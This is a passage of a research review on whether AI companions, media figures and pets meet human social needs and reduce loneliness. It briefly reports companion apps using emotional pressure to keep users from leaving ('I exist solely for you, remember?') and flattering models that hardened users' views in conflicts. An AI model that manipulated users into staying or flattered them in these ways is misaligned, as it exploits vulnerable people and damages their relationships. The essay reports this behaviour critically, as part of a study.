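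The effect was very small. After a day with more company than usual, going from no hurt to the highest level of hurt predicted an increase of about 0.06 on a 0-to-4 scale of time spent. Murray and colleagues argue that people were looking for safety and not just distraction, because the pattern was not statistically significant for time spent on news. But the estimate for news was about two-thirds as large, so the contrast is slight. *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures* (MacNeill and DiTommaso, 2021) gives another reason to doubt that people choose media figures for their safety. MacNeill and DiTommaso expected people who fear rejection to prefer warm, stable television figures, but among 200 viewers, those people tended to favour characters who were themselves tense and apprehensive.

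In the newest synthesis, *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) pooled 17 studies. Stronger engagement with influencers was correlated with better wellbeing and other good outcomes (0.38), but also with bad ones (0.24), particularly compulsive use of social media. Almost all of the studies were one-off surveys, so cheerful people may just get more attached to the influencers they follow. Li, Liu and Liu also intended to cover loneliness, but none of the 17 studies treated it as an outcome. Although research on bonds with media figures goes back seventy years, little of the evidence shows whether they reduce loneliness for longer than an evening.

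### What pets offer that television doesn't

Pets provide some reciprocity and the touch that screens lack, and they let people give care as well as receive affection. A dog, for example, notices when its owner comes home, responds to its name, enjoys being stroked, and needs food and walks. But it can't talk with its owner about problems such as a divorce.

Comparing pet owners with non-owners is a poor way to measure the benefits of having a pet. *Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being* explains that pet owners are often wealthier, which itself benefits health, and that their apparent advantage often disappears when researchers account for such differences. Illness can also keep people from getting a pet, as when someone who can no longer walk far decides against a dog. Other biases could hide a real benefit. If lonely people, such as some widows, are more likely to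 get cats, cat owners could seem lonelier than non-owners even if cats reduce loneliness.

Findings on pets and loneliness depend a good deal on the sample and the analysis. *Dog Companionship and Loneliness in Community‐Dwelling Older Adults* studied 160 people in France aged 75 and over. The 47 dog owners were about as lonely as the others in the raw scores, but less lonely once the researchers adjusted for health and circumstances. *The Link between the Nature of the Human–Companion Animal Relationship and Well-Being* cites a systematic review that found no link between pets and loneliness before the pandemic, but less loneliness among owners during it. Pets may matter more when people have little other company.

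Following people as they acquire a pet removes some of these problems. *Companion dog acquisition and mental well-being* tracked 71 people for eight months. Seventeen got a dog soon after the start, 29 wanted one but agreed to wait, and 25 had no plans to get one. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 60, the new owners scored about 8 points lower than at the start after three months and 7 points lower after eight. Their positive mood did not change. Stein and colleagues found roughly the opposite for media characters, which improved mood but did not change loneliness. With only 17 new owners, the fall in loneliness at eight months could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 13 points, and participants were not randomly assigned to get a dog.

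A few trials did use random assignment. Marian and William Banks (2002) arranged for dogs to visit some residents of American care homes for half an hour at a time over six weeks, and these residents became less lonely than those who had no visits. The dogs might have helped by giving residents something to talk about with each other. In a second trial, in 2005, the same researchers compared visits to one resident with visits to a small group. Loneliness fell more in residents who had the dog to themselves, which suggests that the animal helped directly. (A handler came too, so the residents also had a human visitor.)

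Karen Allen and colleagues (2001) tested whether having a pet affects blood pressure in 48 people who had high blood pressure, worked stressful jobs and lived alone. All of them took medication, and a randomly chosen half also adopted a cat or dog. Six months later, resting blood pressure was similar in the two groups, but it rose less during stressful tasks in those with pets. Nobody has shown in a trial that pets prevent heart attacks or lengthen lives, and doing so would require a very large trial.

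It is hard to tell which feature of a pet benefits its owner. Hae-Jin Ko and colleagues (2016) gave caged crickets, which show no affection and are not very pleasant to stroke, to a randomly chosen half of a group of older people in South Korea. After eight weeks, the keepers had fewer symptoms of depression than those who received only health advice. Having something to look after may be good for people even without affection or pleasant touch. But *Animal Video Lovers Always Have Company* reports that people who engaged more with online animal videos were less lonely, apparently because they had grown attached to the animals, which they could neither touch nor look after. This was a survey, so it can't show that the videos reduced anyone's loneliness.

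### Substitute, supplement or mood repair?

Defenders of AI companions can point to these bonds. Fans and pet owners benefit from partners who can't fully reciprocate, so an AI companion's inability to reciprocate doesn't by itself show that it can't help.

The argument is sound, and it counts against the claim that no substitute gives any benefit. Whether it shows more than that depends on which benefits fans and pet owners get. For media figures, the best-supported benefit is mood repair. Friends improve people's mood too, but so do music and exercise, which nobody considers replacements for friends. The experiments by Derrick and colleagues suggest a more specifically social benefit, protection against feeling rejected, but the effect was brief, and the experiment with video games did not find it.

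Most of the other evidence on media figures is consistent with the idea that these bonds supplement people's relationships. People rate their favourite YouTuber below those they are close to, and the meta-analysis found no sign that fans have unusually few friends. In the diaries, people turned to celebrities on days after they had spent plenty of time with their families. A media figure seems to provide part of what a friend does, at times when friends are absent or are the source of the problem.

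Bonds with media figures may also meet a different need, which is to feel part of a larger community. In *The Need for Social Embeddedness*, Gabriel and Schneider (2024) argue that people watch television, follow celebrities and go to concerts partly for this reason. On this view, which is newer than the social surrogacy idea Gabriel helped propose, a football fan's bond with a striker is valuable partly because thousands of other people share it. The bond could benefit the fan without replacing anything a close friend provides.

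The case for pets as substitutes is stronger, since there is some evidence that they reduce loneliness itself. But none of these trials compared an animal with regular visits from a person, and the longest lasted only six months. Jaye Derrick warned that people who abandon family and friends for television might end up "with fewer resources over time", and the same could happen to dog owners who are content enough with their pet to neglect other people.

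### What changes when the character answers

An AI companion has some features of a media figure and some of a pet, but unlike either, it can talk with its user about the user's own life. The table compares all three with a friend.

| | Media figure | Pet | AI companion on a screen | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to this person | Rarely or never | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talks about this person's life | No | No | Yes | Yes |
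| Offers touch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs this person's care | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared with a wider community | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly no | Often |

As Lotun and colleagues point out, a media figure can't console people with just the right words. An AI companion can at least try, and it can ask a follow-up question. If media characters fail to relieve loneliness because they can't respond to the viewer, software that does respond might succeed, and Stein's finding would be a poor guide to its effects. But a companion that can respond can also reject the user. Jon Snow can't reject a fan, and she can watch the same episode again in ten years. A chatbot may refuse a request, forget her mother's name or become colder after an update. If people value media figures as a refuge from being hurt, a chatbot is a less reliable refuge.

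An AI companion can fit its tone, interests and opinions to one user, whereas a character in a novel is the same for every reader. This should make the companion more comforting, particularly for someone whose circumstances no television writer has thought of. It also makes the user less likely to hear anything unwelcome, while readers of novels sometimes meet people they would never have chosen to know. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* cites earlier research in which lonelier older viewers were more likely to bond with the hosts of shopping channels. Those hosts had to use one sales pitch for everybody, whereas software could adjust its pitch to what a lonely person had told it.

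Conversations with a chatbot are private, so they give users much less to talk about with other people than a series does, which even strangers can discuss if they both love it. If some of the value of following a celebrity comes from belonging to a community of fans, an AI companion will usually lack it, although some users do find each other in online groups.

An AI companion doesn't need looking after, which is convenient for anyone who is ill, poor or often away from home. But a dog's need for walks gets its owner out of the house, and other people stop to greet the dog. Designers could give an AI companion pretend needs, like those of the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized electronic pet from the 1990s that "died" if its owner neglected it. Many children looked after theirs devotedly, and a lonely adult might also enjoy having someone to care for, even if that someone were simulated. But pretend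 needs would also make it harder to close the app, because the user would feel that she was abandoning a creature that depended on her.

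## Why might an artificial partner fail to meet needs that people meet?

Almost everything psychologists know about the benefits of relationships comes from relationships between people. AI companions differ from human partners in many ways, and people who doubt that the benefits extend to AI often argue roughly as follows:

1. Relationships benefit people through certain features, such as feeling understood, helping each other and meeting each other's friends.
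2. An artificial partner lacks some of these features.
3. The missing features are necessary for the benefits.
4. Therefore, the benefits will not carry over to a relationship with an artificial partner.

The conclusion holds only for benefits that depend on a feature the artificial partner lacks. For example, a chatbot's inability to drive someone to hospital doesn't show that it can't cheer them up. The third premise is also hard to establish. A good friend usually listens, helps, disagrees and introduces you to people, so studies of friendship can't easily show which of these a person could do without.

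Without its third premise, the argument supports a more cautious conclusion that is hard to dispute, which is that nobody should assume the benefits of human contact carry over to AI companions until someone has checked. The studies linking isolation to early death, for example, measured ties to people, so they can't show whether ties to chatbots have similar benefits.

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) examined the second premise in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* They used a standard definition from relationship science, which counts two people as close if they influence each other strongly, often, over a long period and through many kinds of activity. Some Replika users have talked to the app for hours a day for years, so a chatbot can meet the conditions on frequency and duration. But it can only talk, whereas friends and partners also cook, travel and raise children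 together. Some users changed their habits on a chatbot's advice, but they could change little about the chatbot except what it said to them. Smith and colleagues considered this unequal influence the greatest difference from human relationships. They expected better technology to remove many of the limits they found, such as poor memory.

It also matters whether a feature has to be real or the user only has to believe in it. Someone who takes a sugar pill for a headache may feel better because they think it is a painkiller. But a person with diabetes who injects water will not lower their blood sugar by believing it is insulin. If a benefit of friendship works like the sugar pill, software could provide it without caring about anyone, as long as the user feels cared for.

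### Feeling understood

In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed that closeness grows when one person reveals something personal and the other responds in a way that makes the first feel understood, validated and cared for. Software can supply this feeling, called perceived responsiveness, more easily than other features of a relationship, because it lies in the user's perception.

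Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a secret to a person or a chatbot, and what they disclosed was equally intimate in both cases. According to PsyPost, *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026) also found that people felt close to a chatbot largely because it made them feel understood and validated.

People can feel cared for by a chatbot even while knowing that it can't care, which Smith and colleagues call "dual consciousness." Laura Machia and colleagues (2024) explain this as a two-stage process. People first respond to the chatbot automatically, much as they would to a person, and then reflect that it is a machine, which weakens the sense of connection. Lonely people may be more likely to skip the second stage.

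If this is right, telling people that a message came from an AI should reduce its effect. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same message, but telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did.

### The same words under a different label

The best-known early experiment is by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI. The researchers told some participants the truth about who wrote the reply and misled others. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, point out that the two effects cancelled out, so people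 felt equally heard by humans and by AI when the labels were accurate.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants to isolate the effect of telling people that a human wrote a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to humans. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive than the others, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them. The difference appeared with several language models and with replies of different lengths and delays. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care.

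That makes sense if people doubt some kinds of empathy from an AI more than others. A reader can check from the text whether a chatbot has grasped why a redundancy is frightening, but can't check its claim to feel their fear, and probably thinks that claim is false. Anat Perry, who worked on the study, made a similar distinction in Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*. She said chatbots can express an understanding of someone's perspective and a wish to help, but a chatbot is "just faking it" when it claims to share a person's pain.

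People can find a message less supportive or empathic even if they think AI only helped to write it. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues felt less supported by a "human" reply if they suspected AI had helped write it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic if they thought an AI had written it, and 0.26 less if they thought a human had written it with AI.

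These experiments measured reactions to a message, whereas *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured how close people felt to a partner after 15 minutes of online conversation. The participants, 492 students at German universities, answered a series of questions and read their partner's answer after each one. Some questions were small talk, and others were personal, such as what the student valued most in a friendship. The partner was either a real student or a fictional one generated by PaLM 2, a Google language model that is long out of date.

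When students thought all their partners were human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students after personal conversations (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). This was probably in part because the AI's characters revealed more about themselves. After small talk, they felt closer to the real students, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers told other students, truthfully or not, that their partner was an AI. These students felt less close to their partner by the end, at 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who believed they were talking to a human. Their closeness still grew by about 1.0 point during the conversation, compared with 1.2 points under the human label. Students who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter answers, so they may have felt less close partly because they put less into the conversation. The AI's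 advantage over human partners did not differ clearly between the two labels, so the data do not fully support the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human".

The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, so none of the partners read what the students wrote. The students felt closer to them anyway, so people can come to feel close to someone who isn't listening, at least in a first conversation.

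### When an AI label helps

In some experiments, people have felt better when they thought support came from an AI than from a person. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 American workers to imagine arriving late at a bookstore job because of a traffic jam. Participants heard a recording of a rude supervisor, wrote about the incident to a "coworker" or an "AI system", and then all heard the same recorded, supportive reply. Those who thought it came from the AI were less anxious and stressed afterwards, and less worried about what their supporter thought of them. A second study replaced the coworker with a stranger from a support hotline in one group and found similar results.

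Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people relax with an AI because they don't expect it to judge them. In a pilot study, people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they expected humans and AI to judge others negatively. The average was 6.2 for humans and 3.8 for AI.

The table shows the effect of the AI label in experiments where the message, or the chatbot that produced it, was the same under both labels. Effects are in standard deviations, and the effect on closeness is calculated from the averages Kleinert and colleagues report.

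| Experiment | Outcome | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Perceived empathy | 0.27 lower |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to the partner | 0.25 lower |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, rude supervisor | Fear of being judged | 0.44 lower |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, rude supervisor | Anxiety | 0.57 lower |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, live chat | Rated effectiveness of the support | 0.33 higher |

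These results are compatible if the AI label affects some outcomes differently from others. A man who has just been shouted at may find an AI's sympathy less caring than a colleague's but feel calmer than he would with the colleague, because he doesn't have to wonder whether the colleague thinks he deserved it. Perhaps the label helps most when people feel ashamed and hurts most when they want someone to share their feelings.

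The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the table suggests, though. The studies with the rude supervisor took place in 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. In a later study, participants described a real unpleasant encounter and received one reply, either from a person or from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Those who heard from the AI were again less afraid of being judged, but they were no less anxious or stressed than the others, and their mood was no better. In the live chat study, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but half were told it was a hotline worker. Some of them may have guessed the truth and rated the "worker" lower as a result.

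Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) had people talk about their feelings for 25 minutes with a partner they believed to be either a person or a chatbot. The emotional benefits were about the same in both cases. Putting a problem into words may help no matter who is listening, as keeping a diary can.

### Which source do people choose?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would reply, but users of AI companions choose for themselves. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In three of their four studies, people imagined a series of events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source.

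People picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the three studies, yet they rated the AI's replies higher. The gap in ratings was between 0.8 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose answers the researchers had selected for quality. Much of the AI's advantage in the first two studies therefore came from being compared with weaker human replies.

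Rubin and colleagues found that people rated the same words lower when they were labelled as AI-written. The ratings in the card experiments are consistent with this, because the AI there wrote better replies, which more than made up for the label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, reports the same pattern across the wider literature, where people rate AI's wording as more empathic, rate any text as less empathic if they think it came from AI, and still tend to prefer human empathy.

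A 57% to 43% split is a fairly mild preference, and some people may have picked the AI out of curiosity. The preference may be stronger when more is at stake. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in the research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

In nearly all of these experiments, the human was a stranger. A friend who remembers what helped someone the last time they lost a job might write a much better reply than a research assistant. The experiments also lasted only minutes. They show that people can feel understood by an AI, but not whether feeling understood by one for years would have the same effects as feeling understood by a spouse for years.

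### Does the label penalty fade with familiarity?

The penalty may exist partly because the technology is new. Cheryl Wakslak, who worked on the 2024 experiment on feeling heard, said in a press release quoted by Labroots (2024) that the effects might change. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also suggest that attitudes to AI empathy can improve with time and familiarity. But none of the labelling experiments described here followed the same people for months to see whether the label bothered them less over time.

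Smith and colleagues describe a survey in which 101 regular Replika users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend or anyone else they were asked about, except a close family member. This is some indirect evidence that knowing a partner is artificial doesn't always keep people at a distance. However, people who dislike talking to software stop doing it, so those who remain may never have minded much that their partner was artificial.

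Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough to create closeness either. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that users of ChatGPT ranked it below all of their human relationships, although they were used to talking to an AI. Perhaps closeness depends on using a product designed for it, or on wanting a relationship.

Familiarity can also make a chatbot less appealing. Smith and colleagues describe a two-week study of new Replika users, whose conversations lasted about 20 minutes on the first day and about 10 from the third day on. The advantages of an AI label may fade too. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that their results depend on what people currently expect of AI. Someone who learns that a chatbot remembers everything, or that a company stores the conversations, may no longer feel safe from judgement.

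People might also start to discount messages from each other. In *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem), Perry warns that if people begin to assume every message is AI-generated, the sense of sincerity may disappear. The gap between the labels would then close because a kind text from a friend had lost some of its value.

### Giving as well as receiving

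According to Smith and colleagues, the main thing a chatbot doesn't provide is the chance to give. It makes only superficial requests, so its user never has to sit with it in a waiting room or spend a weekend helping it move house. The Tyee's *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me* (2026) similarly notes that caring for others is rewarding and reduces stress.

Giving support may even help people live longer. Stephanie Brown and colleagues (2003) followed 423 older American couples for five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die during that time. Receiving support made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for support given. They also adjusted for health, but a person who can carry a neighbour's shopping is probably fitter than one who can't, in ways a questionnaire may miss.

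Part of reciprocity seems to work even when a chatbot with no private life to reveal simulates it. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, a chatbot reduced people's stress most when it both validated their feelings and "disclosed" something about itself. In another, which lasted three weeks, people felt closer to a chatbot that disclosed more, and they told it more in return.

Simulated needs can also make people want to help. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One chatbot said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages kept people in the conversation longer. He argues they trigger the same motivation that makes people look after a child or a sick friend.

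Whether users benefit from caring for an AI companion may depend on why giving helps people. If it helps because they feel useful, a convincing simulation of need might help too, just as keeping a cricket seemed to reduce depression in older people in South Korea. But if it helps because it builds a relationship in which the other person will later return the favour, the need has to be real. A neighbour who is brought soup when she has flu may do the same for the giver next winter, but a user who stays up late to reassure an app loses sleep without building that kind of relationship.

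### Care that costs something

Some critics of AI empathy think human care is valuable because the person giving it could have spent the time on something else, as when a friend listens for an hour. Smith and colleagues, for example, argue that people have limited energy for each other, while a chatbot uses none and gives everyone the same attention.

The card experiments let us test whether a reply must take real effort to make people feel heard. In one of them, participants rated how much effort had gone into each reply. The more effort they perceived, the more the reply made them feel heard. But they thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than the humans', by 0.78 points on a five-point scale, although a chatbot produces such a reply in seconds. People seem to judge effort partly from the text, and length may be one of the cues. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence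 for clinical communication* describes a comparison of chatbot and doctor answers to 195 medical questions. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answers, which were much longer, in 79% of evaluations.

People can feel well cared for by something that has made no sacrifice, but a sacrifice also provides evidence about the future. If a woman has been in a car crash and a colleague leaves his own birthday dinner to be with her, she learns that he will probably come the next time too. A chatbot's reply at two in the morning offers no such evidence, since it would have replied to anybody. People who want to know whom they can rely on need the sacrifice to be real, or they will misjudge who will come when they need help.

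### Being chosen by someone who could leave

Selectivity is a related feature. Paul Eastwick and colleagues (2007) found that students at speed-dating events who particularly liked one partner tended to be liked by that partner in return. Students who liked everyone tended to be less popular, perhaps because it isn't flattering to be liked by someone who likes everyone.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a companion app's affection is less rewarding because the app accepts anyone who downloads it. They cite an experiment in which people talked for 20 minutes to a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The conversations with Replika were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. But the chatbot was much less capable than those of 2026, so people may have liked it less because it was worse at conversation.

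Participants in the same experiment worried less about how they came across to the chatbot, which fits the lower fear of judgement that Raveendhran and Foulk found. A partner that can't reject anyone is safe to talk to, but its approval is worth less for the same reason, and better software won't remove that trade-off. Which matters more probably depends on the person. Someone who has just been humiliated may want safety, while someone who has never felt wanted may get little from a partner that had no choice about accepting them.

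Believing that one has been chosen may be enough for a moment of pleasure, but users of an AI companion will find that belief hard to sustain because they know how they got the app. A company could build a companion that rejected some people or ended relationships with users it classified as boring. The users it accepted might feel flattered, at least until they learned how it chose. It would also reject some of the loneliest people, and few companies would want to lose them as customers.

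### Friction that teaches

People learn from dealing with friends and partners who want different things than they do. A couple who disagree about whether to have his mother to stay must each find out what matters to the other and give something up. Chatbots rarely require this of their users, and designers often try to make them adapt to the user instead. Smith and colleagues mention AutoPal, a chatbot that becomes more outgoing when its user says that she is an extrovert. They worry that such a partner mirrors and reinforces the traits its user already has.

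Experimental evidence suggests that excessive agreement does harm. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss interpersonal conflicts, some from their own lives, with AI models. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less flattering one. They also rated their model's answers higher and were more willing to use it again. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a companion is good for its users' relationships.

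But the better result in that experiment also came from an AI. To learn to see another side of a quarrel, a user has to hear something she doesn't want to hear, but it needn't come from a person. People probably learn some lessons only when they have something to lose, and software can't easily reproduce that risk. A user can ignore a chatbot's objection and close the app, but if she ignores her sister's, her sister may stop coming to dinner.

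A partner that causes no friction can also be a good place to start, provided that the user goes on to more difficult ones. Smith and colleagues quote a Replika user who had been anxious around people and was "now doing things I once was afraid or hesitant to do." Others used chatbots to explore a sexual identity they weren't ready to discuss with anyone they knew.

### Practical help and a wider circle

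Practical help has to be real, because a person who wrongly believes that a friend will lend her the rent still gets evicted. But believing that help is available also has value. Smith and colleagues note that people who think they have support do consistently better, while actually receiving support has mixed effects because helpers can be clumsy. A companion that is available at every hour could provide some of that reassurance. The reassurance is justified for things the companion can do, such as explaining a letter from the tax office, but it could be dangerous if it leads someone living alone to stop arranging for a person to come if she falls.

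Friends also give access to other people. They bring someone to a party, mention a flat that is about to become free, or introduce a future husband. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) studied workers who had found a job through a personal contact, and most of them saw that contact only occasionally or rarely. A chatbot has no relatives or colleagues to introduce. De Freitas suggests this could be one reason a human peer might relieve loneliness more than a chatbot does, since even a stranger could lead to further support.

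Secrecy about a companion may also shrink its user's social circle. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, Replika users were reluctant to tell friends and relatives about their chatbot partner. If users hide the relationship, friends and relatives can't talk with them about it or invite the partner along, as they normally would with a new boyfriend.

The benefit of a wider social circle is contact with other real people, so no belief can replace it. An AI companion could still help provide that contact by suggesting a local choir, helping a user write to an old friend, or introducing two users to each other. It would then be a supplement, and the benefit would come from the people it led the user to.

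### The case for AI empathy

The best-known defence of AI empathy is *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom. It argues that we should judge empathy by what it does for the person who receives it. People find empathy tiring, avoid it when they can, and feel more of it for those they love than for strangers. An AI doesn't get tired, and it can reach people who have nobody else to talk to. Wenger and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, restate the case by asking whether recipients feel cared for, comforted and validated, and AI often does well on that test.

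Desmond Ong, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, said of AI, "It has learned all the right things to say." In the same article, the psychologist Mark Thornton credits this skill to collective human intelligence, since AI learned it from what people have written. A widow who finds comfort in a chatbot's words may therefore be indirectly comforted by thousands of people who once consoled someone else, though none of them knows she exists.

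The defence succeeds if the aim is to comfort someone now, particularly someone who would otherwise have nobody. It is weaker for AI partners in general, because empathy between people leads to more than comfort. A friend who is upset by someone's bad news is more likely to call them again later in the week, or to ask others to be gentle with them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* makes a related distinction in medicine between expressing empathy and being responsible for a patient. It also notes that the comparisons in which AI appeared more empathic than health professionals mostly used written text and often asked onlookers to judge instead of patients.

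### Do needs track experience?

A more general reply to the argument is that needs depend on what people experience, not on what their partner is made of. If people need to feel understood and wanted, then anything that reliably makes them feel that way meets the need, and the third premise is false. Baumeister and Leary's theory leaves room for this view, since it requires that people believe the other party cares. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues supports it, because students grew closer to partners who never read what the students wrote.

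One difficulty with this reply is that people's experience includes what they believe is happening. In the labelling experiments, readers felt less supported when the same text was labelled as written by an AI. So even if only experience counts, the partner's nature matters to anyone who knows about it and minds. It would stop mattering only if users stopped minding or companies deceived them. Whether a pleasant illusion is good for someone is a separate question, more about what makes a life go well than about psychology.

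The other difficulty is that some benefits don't depend on what a person experiences. A neighbour who notices a man's closed curtains and calls an ambulance may save his life even if he never enjoyed her company. The view that people's needs depend on what they experience is most plausible for mood and the pain of loneliness. It is least plausible for whatever part of the link between isolation and early death comes from practical help. So the original argument and this reply can both be right about different benefits.

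### Unusually strong targets for attachment

De Freitas goes further and argues that AI companions may attract stronger attachment than many other partners do. Attachment theory began with infants and their carers, but psychologists also apply it to adults. They look for four signs: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base for exploring the world. De Freitas finds some evidence of all four in users of AI companions.

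De Freitas argues that AI companions combine features that celebrities, pets and human partners each have only in part. An AI companion replies, offers sympathy and approval, and is always available. He calls it a "hyper attachment" object.

In 2023 the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had turned into someone else. Posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn only the loss of a pet more than the loss of their companion, which ranked above every other technology they were asked about, including a favourite app, a game character and a car.

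Of the signs of attachment, the secure base has the weakest evidence, as De Freitas acknowledges. Some studies suggest that using an AI companion helps people connect with others, but few compare it with other kinds of support. Yet this sign matters most for the argument, because it concerns what the attachment enables people to do. Even a secure base may not be enough, since Harlow's infant monkeys had one in their cloth mother and still grew up badly disturbed.

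Strong attachment to an AI companion is evidence that people can bond with something artificial, but it doesn't show that the bond meets the needs a human one would. Attachment also gives users more to lose. People can lose a friend who moves away or dies, but a company can change an AI companion's personality overnight for all its users.

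## Do AI companions reduce loneliness in controlled trials?

Strong attachment to an AI companion doesn't prove that it helps its user. To test whether it does, researchers have to randomly assign people to use an AI or do something else, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. AI companions usually reduced loneliness in trials that measured it straight after a conversation. They mostly made little or no difference in trials that measured it after weeks of use, and one large experiment reportedly found that they made people lonelier.

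### Fifteen minutes of conversation

Most of the favourable evidence comes from a series of experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, adults from an online work platform spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

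Average loneliness fell by 6.8 points in people who talked to the chatbot, 7.1 in those who talked to a person and 3.1 in those who watched YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points in those who did nothing. The chatbot's benefit was therefore 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, 3.7 compared with YouTube, and about zero compared with a person.

The groups were small, though, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to each other. Calculated from the reported statistics, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6.6 points, nearly as large as the relief itself. The experiment would not have detected a difference even if a human partner had been twice as helpful as the chatbot or hardly helpful at all. By the same calculation, the chatbot's advantage over YouTube could be due to chance. The human partners were also strangers doing a paid online task, so even a true tie would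 not show that the chatbot helps as much as a friend.

The researchers told another group that the chatbot was a person. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among those who believed this, somewhat more than among people who knew they were talking to an AI. That fits the experiments in which people found the same words less comforting when they were labeled as coming from an AI. But only 37% of the group believed the chatbot was a person, and the analysis left out the rest, so the believers may have been unusual to begin with.

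Before the conversation, participants also predicted that they would feel lonelier afterwards than they actually did. If people commonly underestimate the benefit in this way, some may avoid AI companions that would give them at least brief relief.

### Does the relief build up?

De Freitas and colleagues then asked people to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version used GPT-4, a more capable model, and stored a summary of information about each user. The comparison group did nothing except rate their loneliness once a day. All seven days were completed by 314 chatbot users and 362 people in the comparison group.

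Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 standard deviations) during each conversation. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. After their conversations, the chatbot users were about 5 points less lonely than the comparison group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), but including them in the analysis gave similar results.

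The relief seems to have gone by the next day. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 on the loneliness scale just before their daily conversations, while the comparison group, which had no conversations, averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring or just got used to them. In a later review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable, and the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls it "momentary" in its abstract. The researchers didn't measure loneliness between conversations, so the relief may have lasted minutes or hours.

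Short-lived relief can still be worth having. Paracetamol doesn't cure a bad back, but someone who takes it every evening may sleep better. The comparison would be misleading if relief from loneliness made people less inclined to look for company, but a week is too short to tell.

### Is feeling heard the reason?

In a third experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested why the conversations helped by giving each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4 with different instructions. One was a caring companion, another was a formal assistant that would discuss any topic but offered no emotional responses, and the last could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar.

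Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and showed no clear change with the limited chatbot. The companion's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the limited chatbot. The second figure overstates the companion's benefit, since 15 minutes with a program that discusses only grammar and sums must be tedious. The comparison with the assistant is more informative, because both could hold a conversation and ran on the same model. It suggests that the companion's caring manner reduced loneliness beyond the effect of having something to do.

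Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, for example by seeming to put itself in their shoes. The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. How competent the chatbot seemed mattered less.

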